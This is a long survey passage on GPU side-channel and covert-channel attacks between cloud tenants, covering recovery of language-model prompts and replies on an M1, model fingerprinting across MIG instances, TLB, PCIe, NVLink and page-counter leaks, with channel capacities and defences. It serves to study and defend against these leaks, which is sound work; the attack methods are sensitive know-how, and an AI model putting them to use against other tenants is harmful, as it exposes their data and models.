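The CPU-only attacker used this method to recover 70.5% to 85.3% of the tokens in replies to medical and financial questions. An attacker with GPU access recovered up to 88.9%. Xu and colleagues don't report how many tokens the attacker's copy of the model would have guessed correctly without the cache readings, so it is hard to tell how much of the score comes from the leak. An early mistake also makes later guesses less reliable, because each depends on the text before it.

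The attack on prompts was simpler. Each prompt mentioned one of 1,000 diseases or one of 100 stock tickers, and the attacker looked for the keyword whose tokens matched the groups the model had read. The CPU-only attacker found the right keyword in 76.3% to 81.2% of cases, and the attacker with GPU access found it in up to 94.8%.

Xu and colleagues fill and probe the cache around each table lookup, but they don't explain how an attacker would know when a lookup in someone else's program begins and ends. The layers that follow the lookup read gigabytes of weights through an 8 MB cache, so a slightly late probe should find mostly traces of those layers. Xu and colleagues also tested only the M1. They expect the attack to work on the M2 after some adjustment, but are less sure about the M3, which manages GPU memory differently.

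None of these timing attacks recovered a model's weights. An ordinary matrix multiplication reads the same addresses and does the same number of operations whatever the weights are, so their values should leave almost no trace in its timing. This argument is based on how the hardware works, and nobody has proved it. It also has exceptions, such as software that saves time by skipping zeros. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an attack that predicted a network's classifications from the time saved this way. A model's size is a weaker reason to think that stealing its weights is infeasible. Xu and colleagues' fastest covert channel could carry one billion 16-bit weights in about 11 hours, although a covert channel needs a program that deliberately sends the data, which a victim doesn't do.

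The argument doesn't cover other kinds of access either. Mohammadi and colleagues report that the BarraCUDA attack recovered the weights of some layers from an NVIDIA GPU by measuring its electromagnetic radiation. The attack needs a probe close to the chip, which the building's owner could place but a cloud tenant could not. A GPU that fails to clear local memory can also leak weights directly, as LeftoverLocals showed.

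### How to read an accuracy figure

Suppose an attack can identify, with 94% accuracy, which of ten known models is running on a neighbour's GPU. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, so the delays contain information about the model. Now suppose the attacker records 1,000 jobs on a shared cluster, and only 50 of them run one of the ten models. The attack identifies about 47 of those 50 correctly. Because the classifier can only output one of the ten models, it also mislabels the other 950 jobs, so less than 5% of its 1,000 labels are correct.

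The attacker can add an eleventh answer, "none of these". If the classifier then rejects 95% of the unfamiliar jobs and none of the familiar ones, it still names about 48 unfamiliar jobs and misnames 3 of the 50 familiar ones. Just under half of the names it gives are now right, although it still scores 94% on its own test.

A short list of candidates can be realistic, however, if it is likely to include the real victim. If a company has announced that its chatbot runs on one of two open models, an attacker only needs to tell those two apart. Similarly, an attacker might know the possible approval rules in Fu and colleagues' study, because an agent framework may document its settings.

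It also helps to compare the scores below with random guessing, since all of them come from choosing among options that the researchers had listed in advance.

| What the attacker identifies | Source | Choices | Random guess | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website that Chrome is loading | Kim and colleagues | 200 | 0.5% | 92.1% |
| Network that the victim is training | Kim and colleagues | 20 | 5% | 94.4% (F1) |
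| Agent's approval rule | Fu and colleagues | 2 | 50% | 94.2% |
| Disease in a prompt, CPU-only attack | Xu and colleagues | 1,000 | 0.1% | 76.3–78.2% |
| Stock ticker in a prompt, CPU-only attack | Xu and colleagues | 100 | 1% | 80.5–81.2% |

The 94.2% and 94.4% scores are very different achievements, despite being nearly equal. The lowest score in the table, 76.3% on diseases, is among the most informative because the task was to identify one disease out of a thousand.

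Other programs on the GPU add noise. On the RTX 4090, Kim and colleagues scored 95.8% when only the attacker and the victim were running. With one to three background programs, the average fell to 85.9% if the number was the same during the rehearsal and the attack. If the number changed between the two, the average fell to 67.7%, and the worst case was 50.2%, which is still ten times better than guessing. The attacker can use NVIDIA's ordinary monitoring tool to see roughly how many other programs are running, and choose a classifier to suit. Training a network repeats the same work many times, which gives the attacker more chances, but repetition helps only if the classifier's errors are random. A classifier trained under the wrong conditions may make the same mistake each time.

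The rehearsal may also not match the victim's machine. When Naghibijouybari and colleagues trained a classifier on websites in a full-screen browser and tested it on smaller windows, its precision dropped below 10%. Estimating the window size first and then using a classifier trained for that size brought precision back above 90%, so a drop like this may be only temporary. Kim and colleagues report no test of a classifier on a GPU model other than the one it was trained on, and Fu and colleagues rehearsed on the victim's own card. A tenant has legitimate access to the card it shares and can rehearse there, but it would have to start again if the provider moved the victim elsewhere.

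The way researchers split their data into training and test sets can raise a score too. Kim and colleagues recorded each website repeatedly over about four days, shuffled the recordings, and tested on one fifth of them at a time, so the classifier had trained on recordings from before and after nearly every test visit. A real attacker has only earlier recordings, and news sites change every day. For the attack on neural networks, they captured the test recordings separately from the training recordings.

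### Which defences are worth their cost

Most tenants seldom need the counters, so an operator should leave them restricted. The restriction works only if tenants can neither choose the driver nor get profiling rights. It does not stop the attacks described by Kim, Fu and Xu and their respective colleagues, in which attackers time their own work.

A spy learns less from measurements that are coarse enough. Naghibijouybari and colleagues tested this on their free-memory attack with 50 websites. Limiting the spy to two queries a second still left its precision at about 40%. Rounding the answers to steps of 8 MB cut precision to about 7%, and combining 4 MB steps with the query limit cut it to almost 4%, close to the 2% of a random guess.

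Restricting timers is harder. The differences that Kim and colleagues measure are around half a millisecond, and CUDA's timer can resolve half a microsecond. The timer would have to be about a thousand times coarser to hide these differences, and developers need it to tune their programs. An attacker may also use another clock. Apple's GPUs have no reliable fine timer, so Xu and colleagues did their timing on the CPU.

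Kim and colleagues suggest giving every program turns of equal length, which they say Kubernetes could do by assigning each container the same number of shares. They report no test of this, and it may not work. Their probe works because a program with little to do gives up its turn early, and an equal limit on turns does not change that. To stop the leak, the scheduler would also have to leave the GPU idle for the rest of each short turn.

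Under constant-shape execution, the victim does the same amount of work in the same order whatever its data is, so the timing reveals nothing about the data. *Telekine* (2020) shows that an observer could classify photographs from the timing of the GPU kernels that processed them. Its design uses constant-shape execution to protect customers from a cloud provider they don't trust, by making everything the provider can observe independent of the secret data.

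Making every step look the same usually wastes work. Fu and colleagues replayed the expert choices of another open model on a programmable test chip and padded every step to the same size. The success rate for recovering the approval rule from the chip's power use fell from 87.5% to 52.8%, close to chance, but the chip was active for more than twice as many cycles. Faster software may give some of this protection without the extra work. When they profiled the serving program vLLM, which combines the experts into a fixed sequence, each of 360 steps launched the same 216 kernels. But they profiled the model writing its answer, whereas their attack timed it reading the task, and they did not try the attack on vLLM. A constant shape also does not hide which model is running, because an attacker could recognise the fixed sequence of kernels.

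An operator can also move the secret decision out of the model. Fu and colleagues had the model always propose an action, and a separate program then decided whether to ask the user. Their classifier's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 37.5%, counting cases where it gave no answer as wrong. But the program had reliable labels for every action, which an agent that can do anything on a computer doesn't have.

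For an operator who can't change the tenants' software, the most dependable defence is to keep untrusted programs off the hardware that the victim uses. On an M1 Mac this means the whole computer, because the attacker needs only the CPU. In a data centre, putting the attacker on a different GPU or in a separate MIG instance may be enough to stop the time-slice probe. Fu and colleagues tried both, and the probe detected nothing, although other signals do cross between MIG instances.

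## Judging whether hardware partitions keep tenants apart

Fu and colleagues' probe detected nothing across MIG instances because it measures how long the GPU spends on another program's turn, and programs in separate instances run on their own compute units instead of taking turns. But the instances are still on the same chip, and researchers have found several ways for a tenant in one to detect what a tenant in another is doing.

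### What NVIDIA promises

MIG gives each instance its own compute units, cache slices and memory. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA claims that this separation keeps workloads in different instances from interfering with each other in the L2 cache, which would rule out attacks such as Prime+Probe.

NVIDIA designed the generation of MIG introduced with the H100 in 2022 to support confidential computing, which is meant to protect a tenant's data from the machine's operator as well as from other tenants. NVIDIA's white paper on confidential computing lists cache side channels as mitigated. Gu and colleagues' results cover only MIG without confidential computing, because NVIDIA had not yet released the driver needed to use the two together.

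MIG closes some leaks that sharing methods with weaker isolation leave open. In 2024, Miao, Zhang and colleagues studied the parts of NVIDIA GPUs that process video and images in *Veiled Pathways*. Under MPS, all the programs on a card use the same video decoder, and any of them can read how busy it is through NVIDIA's monitoring library. A spy program that checked five times a second correctly identified which of 40 websites with videos a user was visiting 89.2% of the time. Adding the record of free device memory that Naghibijouybari and colleagues had used raised this to 98.3%. MIG gives each instance its own media engines, so one instance should not be able to see another's use of them.

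However, NVIDIA has never claimed that MIG divides everything. Its list of separate parts leaves out the PCIe bus, so a careful reader of the documentation could have predicted a leak through the bus. A leak through the L2 cache, which is on the list, contradicts what NVIDIA told its customers.

### The TLB and the PCIe bus

On NVIDIA's Ampere-generation A100 and A30 GPUs, MIG instances share the last level of the TLB, the cache of address translations. *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023) showed how to use this to send data from one instance to another. A program that uses many addresses pushes out its neighbour's translations, which slows the neighbour's next accesses. The covert channel carried more than 25,000 bits per second with over 99.5% of them correct, even while the GPU was training a neural network.

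Zhang and colleagues also made a preliminary attempt to recognise programs running in other instances. According to Gu and colleagues, their method could tell image-recognition networks apart only while the victim was loading its model. Zhang and colleagues also built a defence against the covert channel. NVIDIA says it has mitigated the leak in its next GPU generation, Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200. Gu and colleagues repeat that claim but report no test of it.

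The PCIe bus has no such fix. Miao and colleagues divided an A100 into seven instances and timed a copy from the server's main memory to one of them. The time rose roughly in proportion to the number of instances copying at once, which shows that MIG does not reserve a share of the bus for each. A sender in one instance could therefore signal a 1 to another by copying data and a 0 by staying idle. The fastest version carried 6,800 bits per second with an error rate of 3.3%.

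Miao and colleagues turned this into an attack by having a victim run one of 12 language models with weight offloading, which keeps part of a model in main memory and copies it to the GPU when needed. Bus traffic over time differed between models, and the attacker identified the right one 93.75% of the time. The monitoring library reports this traffic to ordinary users, so the attacker didn't have to time anything.

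The attack depends on the offloading, but the victim models were the size of BERT and GPT-2, which would normally fit in an instance's own memory. A model that stays in device memory uses the bus only for its prompts and replies, and Gu and colleagues consider the attack difficult in that case. They also note that other devices on the bus add noise. The leak matters most for tenants who run a large model in a small instance, or who train a model and feed it data continually.

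### Memory barriers reach every partition

Gu and colleagues presented *Behind Bars* at USENIX Security in August 2026. They first tested NVIDIA's isolation claim on an H100. A program in one instance filled every set of its own part of the L2 cache, waited while a program in another instance used the GPU in various ways, and then checked whether any of its data had been evicted. In 1,000 repetitions, no load or store in the other instance evicted anything. The partitions worked as designed, and Prime+Probe does not work across them.

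Gu and colleagues found one exception. When any program on the GPU closes its context, the GPU flushes the whole L2 cache, including the parts that belong to other instances. They think an attacker would struggle to exploit this, because programs usually close their contexts only when they exit. Even so, the flush means that an operation in one instance can affect all of them.

Memory barriers do the same and are much more frequent. A GPU may complete a program's memory operations in a different order from the one written. A memory barrier is an instruction that prevents this by making a thread finish its earlier memory operations before it starts any later ones. A barrier's scope can be one block of threads, the whole GPU or the whole system. On a GPU with MIG enabled, whole-GPU scope still includes the other tenants' instances.

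Gu and colleagues discovered this with NVIDIA's profiler. They ran a kernel in one instance that only counted upwards in a loop, and the profiler recorded about 2,000 requests to the L2 cache. When a program in another instance repeatedly launched kernels, the count for the same loop rose to about 43,000. Nearly all the extra requests were memory barriers, though the loop contained none. To confirm where they came from, the researchers had the program in the other instance issue barriers directly. Barriers limited to one block of threads did not change the first instance's count, but barriers for the whole GPU or the whole system raised it.

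Few programs issue such barriers themselves, but Gu and colleagues conclude that the driver issues them whenever a program launches a kernel, creates or closes a context, or makes certain calls to copy, fill or free memory. Launches are by far the most common. Answering a single prompt with the open language model GPT-Neo 1.3B took about 19,000 kernel launches, 905 copies and 72 calls to fill memory.

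An attacker without special rights can't use the profiler, so Gu and colleagues looked for an effect on timing. Kernel launches in one instance slowed loads in another by less than 1%. With ordinary loads, normal variation hid this effect in any single measurement. But NVIDIA's chips also have a barely documented kind of load, apparently for programs that need stricter ordering, and its timing is much steadier. Launches in the other instance slowed these loads by only 0.7% on average, yet the measurements with and without launches were clearly separated.

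The signal reveals when a neighbour launches kernels but not what they contain. Launching kernels more often produced more barriers, but launching a kernel with more threads did not. The attacker also can't tell which neighbour caused a delay. The capacity of Gu and colleagues' covert channel fell from 1,570 bits per second to 770 when two other programs on the GPU were each launching 3,000 kernels per second.

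### What the launches give away

A language model launches the same sequence of kernels for each token it generates, and the sequence differs between models. Gu and colleagues recorded 20 open models 300 times each, with varied prompts, and trained a classifier on the recordings. It identified the model with an average F1 score of 94.3%, compared with about 5% for random guessing. Each model had to fit in an instance, so none has more than about three billion parameters. As in other fingerprinting tests, the victim always ran a model from the attacker's list.

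The launches also reveal the two stages of a model's answer. The model first processes the whole prompt at once, in a few fairly long kernels, and then writes its reply one token at a time, in many short ones. The second stage therefore produces a denser signal that lasts longer with each token. For GPT-Neo 1.3B, Gu and colleagues determined the exact number of tokens in replies of 30 to 100 tokens with 97.4% accuracy. They could estimate the prompt's length only in steps of about 15 tokens, or 11 words, with just over 90% accuracy. With Llama 3.2 1B, the first stage was so short that the prompt's length was very difficult to estimate.

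The lengths of a prompt and its reply can suggest what kind of task the user set. For example, a long prompt with a short reply is typical of a summary. Such information is far less than the text Xu and colleagues recovered on an M1 Mac, but it may still matter to a law firm or a hospital, for which the times and sizes of requests can be sensitive even without the text.

All of this assumes that the victim answers one prompt at a time. A busy service combines several prompts in a batch, so the attacker sees several replies end at different moments without knowing which prompt each belongs to. Gu and colleagues argue that people mostly use MIG for light loads, where batches of one are common. That is plausible for a developer's private model, but less so for a company that serves many customers from one instance and so has good reason to batch.

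Other programs also leaked information about their inputs. Gu and colleagues ran breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network from one starting point, on five social-network datasets. The launch pattern depends on the number of nodes and connections, and the classifier identified the dataset with an F1 score of 98.4%. The researchers also tested a program that finds objects in photographs, using 50 pictures from traffic cameras. The program does more work when a picture contains more objects, and the attacker could tell light traffic from heavy traffic with a score of 83%, while random guessing would be right half the time.

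The most striking score, 99%, came from a mixture-of-experts model. The attacker identified which of 20 prompts of equal length the model was processing, but had recorded all 20 in advance. The result shows that a prompt's content can influence the launch pattern, but not that an attacker could read an unknown prompt.

The H200 behaved like the H100. On the A100 and A30, barriers also crossed between instances, but launching a kernel did not trigger any. Two cooperating programs could therefore still communicate on those cards, but a spy could not follow a language model's activity. A victim might still expose itself if it copies memory often because its model doesn't fit in memory. Hopper thus introduced a new leak, even if it fixed the TLB leak as NVIDIA says. The results were the same with every driver version the researchers tried, from August 2024 to July 2025.

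NVIDIA told the researchers that its newer Blackwell GPUs isolate instances more strongly and weaken the signal relative to the noise, but they did not test a Blackwell card. A weaker signal can still leak information, because an attacker can often average many measurements of a victim that repeats the same computation. The researchers also did not test AMD's comparable partitioning mode on the MI300X, because they had no access to one.

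### Page counters on the GH200

NVIDIA's GH200 puts a 72-core CPU and a Hopper GPU on one module, with a fast link that lets the GPU read the CPU's memory directly. This helps programs whose data doesn't fit in the GPU's own memory. Reading across the link is slower than reading the GPU's own memory, so the hardware counts how often the GPU accesses each region of CPU memory. Once a count reaches a threshold, the driver moves the busy page, a 64 KB block, to the GPU.

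Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, found that the GPU has only 256 of these counters, shared by all MIG instances. The counters form eight sets of 32, and each counter covers 2 MB of physical memory. When a set is full, a new region takes over one of its counters and the old region's count restarts from zero.

A spy can exploit shared access counters much as Prime+Probe exploits a cache. It accesses one of its own pages until the count is just below the threshold for moving the page to the GPU, waits, and then makes the last few accesses. The page moves if the counter was undisturbed, so if it stays where it was, another program has probably taken the counter during the wait. A page's physical address determines which set of counters it uses, and ordinary programs can't see physical addresses. Nazaraliyev and colleagues used a modified driver to work out the mapping,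 but their attack needs no special rights.

To test the attack, the researchers ran ten small benchmark programs in one instance and a spy program in another. The spy identified which benchmark was running with about 94% accuracy, compared with 10% for random guessing. But the researchers had first altered the benchmarks to keep their data in ordinary CPU memory, because the counters record nothing about data in device memory, where machine-learning programs normally put their weights. The result is therefore relevant to GH200 tenants whose GPU programs use data in CPU memory, such as a chatbot whose working data has outgrown the GPU's memory, but it is weak evidence about other tenants.

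The counters belong to physical addresses and keep their values after a process ends. The driver clears them only when a process starts on an idle GPU, so on a GPU that always has some program running, a count may pass from one program to the next. Nazaraliyev and colleagues suggest that a spy with a page in the same 2 MB region as the victim's could use this to estimate how many times the victim accessed the region, to within 5%.

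Their other leak is in the driver and requires no changes to the victim's program. The driver moves pages in stages, using a queue and locks that it also uses for other tenants' requests. A spy can tell when the driver is busy by measuring how long its own page takes to move. Recordings of this delay distinguished 25 sample CUDA programs with a score of up to 93.6%, and 20 language models with up to 93.7%.

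The spy could also recognise programs that did not use the GPU, naming the right one of 25 CPU benchmarks up to 89% of the time. Nazaraliyev and colleagues attribute this to a lock that CPU threads hold while they change a process's memory map, and that the driver needs to read the map. But each Linux process has its own such lock, so this doesn't obviously explain how a separate program delays the spy. The cause may be something else that the two programs share.

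One of their tests checked whether an attacker can prepare on one machine and attack another, which is uncertain in most fingerprinting work. They trained a classifier on recordings from a GH200 at CloudLab, a research facility, and tested it on a GH200 with a different driver, rented from the cloud company Lambda. Accuracy dropped on the second machine, but the classifier still identified the correct model out of 20 for 72% of the recordings, far above the 5% expected from guessing.

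However, that classifier relied on the burst of activity while a model loads, and a service that loads its model once and then runs for weeks produces few such bursts for a spy to observe. Similarly, Nazaraliyev and colleagues estimated how many tokens a small model, Gemma 3 1B, had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens, but their method relied on finding the moment when the program began to shut down. A chatbot that stays loaded between prompts would not shut down after each reply. The researchers used only 20 different prompts and report no test on such a chatbot.

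NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it does not consider their findings a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, the family of links that connects the two halves of the GH200. They reply that their attack doesn't need a shared link. They are right, since the tenants share the counters and the driver. Whether the leak is too coarse to matter depends on the tenant.

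Giving each tenant a virtual machine with its own driver might reduce the delays, but NVIDIA's virtual GPU software does not support Arm machines such as the GH200. On other machines, separate drivers may not be enough. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite another study, *MIGraine*, that found a leak through page faults between MIG instances even when each belonged to a separate virtual GPU.

### How much the channels can carry

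Raw speed overstates what a covert channel can carry, because the receiver doesn't know which bits are wrong. The sender has to add redundant bits so that the receiver can correct the errors. Information theory sets a limit on what remains. If a channel carries *R* bits per second and flips each bit with probability *e*, its capacity is

*C* = *R* × (1 − *H*(*e*)), where *H*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂ (1 − *e*).

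*H*(*e*) is the share of the channel's raw bit rate lost to errors. It is 0 when every bit arrives correctly and 1 when half the bits are wrong, because guessing would then be just as accurate.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues' counter channel carried 8,500 bits per second, and 1.5% of them were wrong. For *e* = 0.015, *H* is 0.091 + 0.021 = 0.112, so the capacity is 8,500 × 0.888, or about 7,500 bits per second. Using two sets of counters at once raised the speed to 15,500 bits per second, but it also raised the error rate to about 5%. *H* is then 0.216 + 0.070 = 0.286, and the capacity is 15,500 × 0.714, or about 11,000 bits per second. The second set increased the raw speed by 82% but the capacity by only 47%.

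The same sum makes the other channels comparable.

| Source | What the tenants share | GPU | Raw bits per second | Error rate | Usable bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | TLB | Ampere generation | Over 25,000 | Under 0.5% | About 23,900 |
| Miao and colleagues | PCIe bus | A100 | 6,800 | 3.3% | About 5,400 |
| Gu and colleagues | Memory barriers | H100 | Not comparable | Not comparable | 1,570 |
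| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | Page counters, one set | GH200 | 8,500 | 1.5% | About 7,500 |
| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | Page counters, two sets | GH200 | 15,500 | About 5% | About 11,000 |
| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | Driver's handling of page moves | GH200 | 8,100 | 4% | About 6,100 |

Gu and colleagues published their peak as a capacity, so it needs no conversion. The three GH200 figures are approximate. The formula assumes that errors are flipped bits, but Nazaraliyev and colleagues also counted missing and extra bits, which are harder to correct. Their driver channel worked in only about half of their runs, and its figure applies only to those runs.

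At 7,500 bits per second, a malicious program could pass a 256-bit encryption key to a partner in another instance in a thirtieth of a second, and a page of plain text in about three seconds. Sending a model with a billion 16-bit weights would take more than three weeks, or nearly four months over Gu and colleagues' channel. MIG makes it impractical to leak a large model this way, but it does not prevent a planted program from leaking passwords or keys. An operator who relies on cutting off a program's network access to contain it should not let an untrusted tenant use another instance of the same GPU.

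### Reducing the exposure between instances

Each of these attacks relied on something that MIG does not partition, such as the TLB, the bus, the page counters or the driver, or on an operation that applies to the entire GPU. None of them read another tenant's memory or got past the division of the cache itself. An operator considering a new card can check what its tenants would still share.

Tenants can avoid some of the leaks by changing how they run their models. A model that fits entirely in device memory leaks little through the PCIe bus or the page counters. Keeping it loaded removes most of the signals that come from loading and shutting down, and batching prompts makes the length of individual replies harder to infer. These measures have few drawbacks, and many services already use them for speed. They don't hide the barriers that kernel launches trigger, so a neighbouring tenant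 may still be able to identify the model.

Gu and colleagues propose two defences against that. First, a tenant could rent a second instance and have it issue barriers at random to hide the real ones. This uses an extra slice of the GPU, and Gu and colleagues do not report how much noise would be enough. The tenant's own program could issue the random barriers instead, but barriers slow down their own instance far more than they slow the others. Second, programmers could merge many short kernels into a few long ones, so that there are fewer launches to observe. That takes a lot of work, and many programs depend on NVIDIA's closed libraries, whose short kernels a customer can't merge.

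The more complete fixes would have to come from the vendor. NVIDIA could give each instance its own group of page counters, or a fixed share of the PCIe bus. Miao and colleagues expect a fixed share to reduce overall speed, because an instance could no longer use bandwidth that its neighbours leave idle. They mention adjusting each tenant's traffic dynamically as a compromise, but have not tried it.

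Some proposed monitors watch the GPU's performance counters for signs of an attack, but Nazaraliyev and colleagues note that MIG separates those counters by instance, so a monitor in the victim's instance is unlikely to notice an attacker in another. They suggest monitoring from the host, where the operator can observe all instances at once.

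## Judging leaks between virtual machines and between separate GPUs

An operator can separate tenants with virtual GPUs instead of MIG, or give each tenant a whole card. Researchers have measured leaks under both arrangements, through the TLB of a time-sliced virtual GPU, the links between cards, and the server's main memory.

### Virtual GPUs and the TLB

*Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (Jin, Guo and Zhang, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026) shows how one virtual machine can spy on another through a time-sliced virtual GPU. The researchers used NVIDIA's A10. Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent rent out virtual GPUs based on that card.

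The virtual machines take turns on the GPU, each lasting about two milliseconds. Their kernels never run at the same time, so the attacker needs a part of the GPU that keeps a trace of the victim's activity after the turn ends. The L2 cache is a poor choice because a victim can read enough data in two milliseconds to replace everything in it. The TLB fills more slowly because each entry covers far more memory than a cache line. Programs on these virtual GPUs also got the same virtual addresses on every run, even with address randomisation on, so the same work left a similar trace each time.

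Jin and colleagues therefore applied Prime+Probe to the last level of the TLB, and virtualisation made this difficult in several ways.

With CUDA's 2 MB pages, the attacker did not have enough memory to fill a set of its choice in the A10's last-level TLB. The TLB has 256 sets of eight entries, and with pages of that size each entry covers 32 MB of addresses. The attacker therefore needs 32 MB × 8 × 256 = 64 GB, but the card has 24 GB and a virtual machine usually gets between 4 and 12 GB. Earlier TLB research relied on a memory feature that virtual GPUs don't offer. Jin and colleagues found that graphics interfaces allocate 64 KB pages and that a compute kernel can use this memory too. Each entry then covers 1 MB, so 2 GB is enough.

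The attacker also has to fill the TLB before the victim's turn and check it right after. The attacker's kernel monitors the GPU's clock, and a sudden jump means that another virtual machine has had a turn. Checking and refilling the TLB takes about 0.1 milliseconds, while the shortest turn that Jin and colleagues measured was about one millisecond.

A victim that draws graphics touches almost every set in a single turn, so an attacker learns little from detecting that it used a set. Jin and colleagues instead measured how many of the eight entries the victim had replaced, because the time to read them all back rises roughly in line with that number. Leftover data in the L2 cache disturbed these timings, so the attacker clears that cache before each wait. With the same eight entries replaced, clearing the cache cut the standard deviation of the timings from 2,845 clock cycles to 157.

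These solutions worked on the A10, the only card on which Jin and colleagues report the complete attack.

### A game and a hundred websites

The researchers ran both case studies on their own server, where the attacker had one virtual machine and the victim had another. They gave each virtual machine 8 GB to match a product that Microsoft rents out.

In the first, the victim was playing Counter-Strike 2, a shooting game in which players hide and ambush each other. The attacker could tell from the TLB whether the victim's character was moving, because the game redraws much less when the character stands still. To find where the character was hiding, a second player walked behind a wall near each likely hiding place. The game doesn't draw a player hidden by a wall, but it appears to do a little GPU work to check whether the player is hidden, and five seconds of measurements were enough to detect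 that work. The researchers tried six hiding places on each of four maps, and the measurement passed the threshold only at the right place on every map. However, the results cover only one true hiding place per map, so the evidence for the attack is four successes.

In the second study, the victim visited one of 100 websites in Microsoft's Edge browser. A classifier trained on recordings from one virtual machine identified the correct site for 91% of visits from another, compared with 1% for random guessing. It identified 44 of the sites on all 20 test visits, but two sites on only 9 of the 20. Training and testing on separate virtual machines makes this result more convincing than a score from shuffled recordings, though the victim still visited only sites on the attacker's list. The paper also reports 100 training recordings for each site, which would total 10,000, but gives the total as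 5,000.

Real clouds were a smaller part of the study by Jin and colleagues, who rented virtual machines from Microsoft and Alibaba, recorded the TLB, and found almost no background activity. They argue that this makes the attack easier than on a busy CPU server. But the TLB may also have been quiet because the card had no other active tenant, in which case an attacker would have had nobody to spy on.

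### What would carry over to a machine-learning victim

Neither victim was a machine-learning program. But the TLB records address translations for any kernel, and Jin and colleagues note that the method in the earlier TLB study on MIG could distinguish six machine-learning frameworks.

A neural network's layers sit at different addresses, and reading all the weights of a model of several gigabytes takes longer than one turn. An attacker should therefore see different sets fill up as the model runs from layer to layer, and might recognise a published model from the pattern. The pattern would be less detailed than for a browser, because CUDA programs normally use the larger pages. An 8 GB model needs only 256 entries of 32 MB each, or about one per set.

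Recovering text looks much less likely. Xu and colleagues' attack on the M1 depended on seeing which small part of the embedding table the model had read. Here, a single TLB entry covers thousands of rows of that table, and the attacker gets only one reading per turn, after the victim has done a lot of other work.

The length of a chatbot's reply may be easier to get. The attacker sees the GPU's clock jump by roughly the length of the other virtual machine's turn, and Kim and colleagues used the same signal between ordinary processes. Jin and colleagues found that turn lengths varied on virtual machines rented from Microsoft and Vultr, a smaller cloud company, which means that both use NVIDIA's default "best effort" schedule. Nobody in these studies tried using this signal to follow a chatbot in another virtual machine. Turn lengths barely varied under NVIDIA's two other schedules, which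 give each virtual machine an equal or a fixed share. An operator could weaken the signal by choosing one of those, but Jin and colleagues don't say whether a victim with little to do still gets a full turn. Those schedules would probably not stop the TLB attack, which needs only that the two virtual machines alternate.

Jin and colleagues reported the leak to NVIDIA. The company decided that it was not a bug, lifted its embargo in March 2025, and said that newer GPUs will isolate the TLB better. On existing cards, the most complete fix would be to empty the TLB after every turn. Only NVIDIA can add that to its closed software, and Jin and colleagues think it may be too slow for real services, because every program would have to rebuild its translations each time. A tenant could also make random memory accesses to blur the pattern, or move elsewhere when it sees unusual TLB misses. They propose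 these measures without testing them. Until NVIDIA changes the hardware or the software, a time-sliced virtual GPU does not hide a tenant's activity from the others on the same card.

### GPUs joined by NVLink

NVLink, which connects the two halves of the GH200, also connects separate GPUs. A program can use it to read memory on another card, and the data may be in that card's L2 cache. In *Spy in the GPU-box* (2023), Dutta and colleagues used this to run Prime+Probe on another GPU's cache, the first attack of this kind between GPUs. The spy needs memory on the victim's card, so a provider can prevent the attack by confining each tenant to its own GPUs.

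In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) studied the traffic on the links instead and found two leaks. First, a copy over a link takes longer when another program is using the same link, and even a four-byte transfer by the other program delayed it by more than 10%. Second, NVIDIA's performance counters for NVLink include the total traffic of all programs on the link, so a spy can subtract its own traffic to find how much the others sent.

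The researchers tested a machine with eight P100 GPUs, which use first-generation NVLink, and a Google Cloud server with eight V100s, which use the second generation. They did not test the third generation, which came with the A100, or the switches that now connect many GPUs at once.

On the V100 server, a sender and receiver used the delays to communicate at 70,590 bits per second, with an error rate of 4.78%. By the formula in the previous section, that leaves about 51,000 usable bits per second, more than any of the channels between MIG instances in that section's table.

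The reported F1 scores for the spying attacks take both wrong and missed answers into account. The highest, 97.78%, came from identifying which of 18 programs was running on two V100s. Eight of the programs simulated molecules, and ten trained small neural networks. A random guess would be right about 6% of the time. Timing alone gave 96.77%, so restricting the counters would have made almost no difference. With the victim spread over eight V100s, the best scores fell to 85.40% with the counters and 73.41% without them.

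In these tests, the attacker and victim shared a virtual machine, and the attacker could copy data between the same two GPUs as the victim. These conditions fit a laboratory server with several users better than a cloud where each customer has its own cards.

In the attack across virtual machines, the attacker had less access and could not slow or time the victim's traffic. The victim had GPUs 0 and 1, the attacker had GPUs 2 and 3, and neither used the link between GPU 1 and GPU 2. GPU 2's counters still changed in a pattern that followed the transfers between the victim's two cards. The attacker used this pattern to identify which of 50 cartoon characters the victim was drawing in Blender, a 3D graphics program, with an F1 score of 88.57%. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

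Zhang, Marquez and colleagues describe this as a leak across virtual machines on Google Cloud, but they rented one server with four GPUs and divided it into the two virtual machines themselves. The experiment shows that a link between two tenants' cards can leak even when it carries no data, but not that Google ever places two customers on cards with such a link. The victim was a graphics program. A neural network training on two cards exchanges data at every step, so it might be just as recognisable, but they did not test one across virtual machines.

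NVIDIA's drivers can restrict these counters, but the attacker gets around this by using an older driver, as in *Leaky DNN*. In the test inside one virtual machine, the attacker's F1 score stayed above 40% even with a limit of one reading per second. Providers that rent out linked GPUs would do better to switch off the links between different customers' cards, and customers can ask whether their provider does this.

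### GPUs with no link between them

Even without NVLink, two GPUs in a server read and write the same main memory. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* that a tenant on one GPU can use this to detect what a language model on another is doing.

A GPU copies data to main memory without involving the CPU's cores. The server's input/output memory management unit (IOMMU) checks each address and translates it using tables stored in main memory. In the researchers' workstation, each of the two GPUs had its own IOMMU and translation cache, but both GPUs' data and table lookups passed through one memory controller, the circuit that handles requests to the memory chips. The attacker ran a kernel that repeatedly read its own buffer in main memory and timed each read. The reads slowed when the victim wrote to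 main memory.

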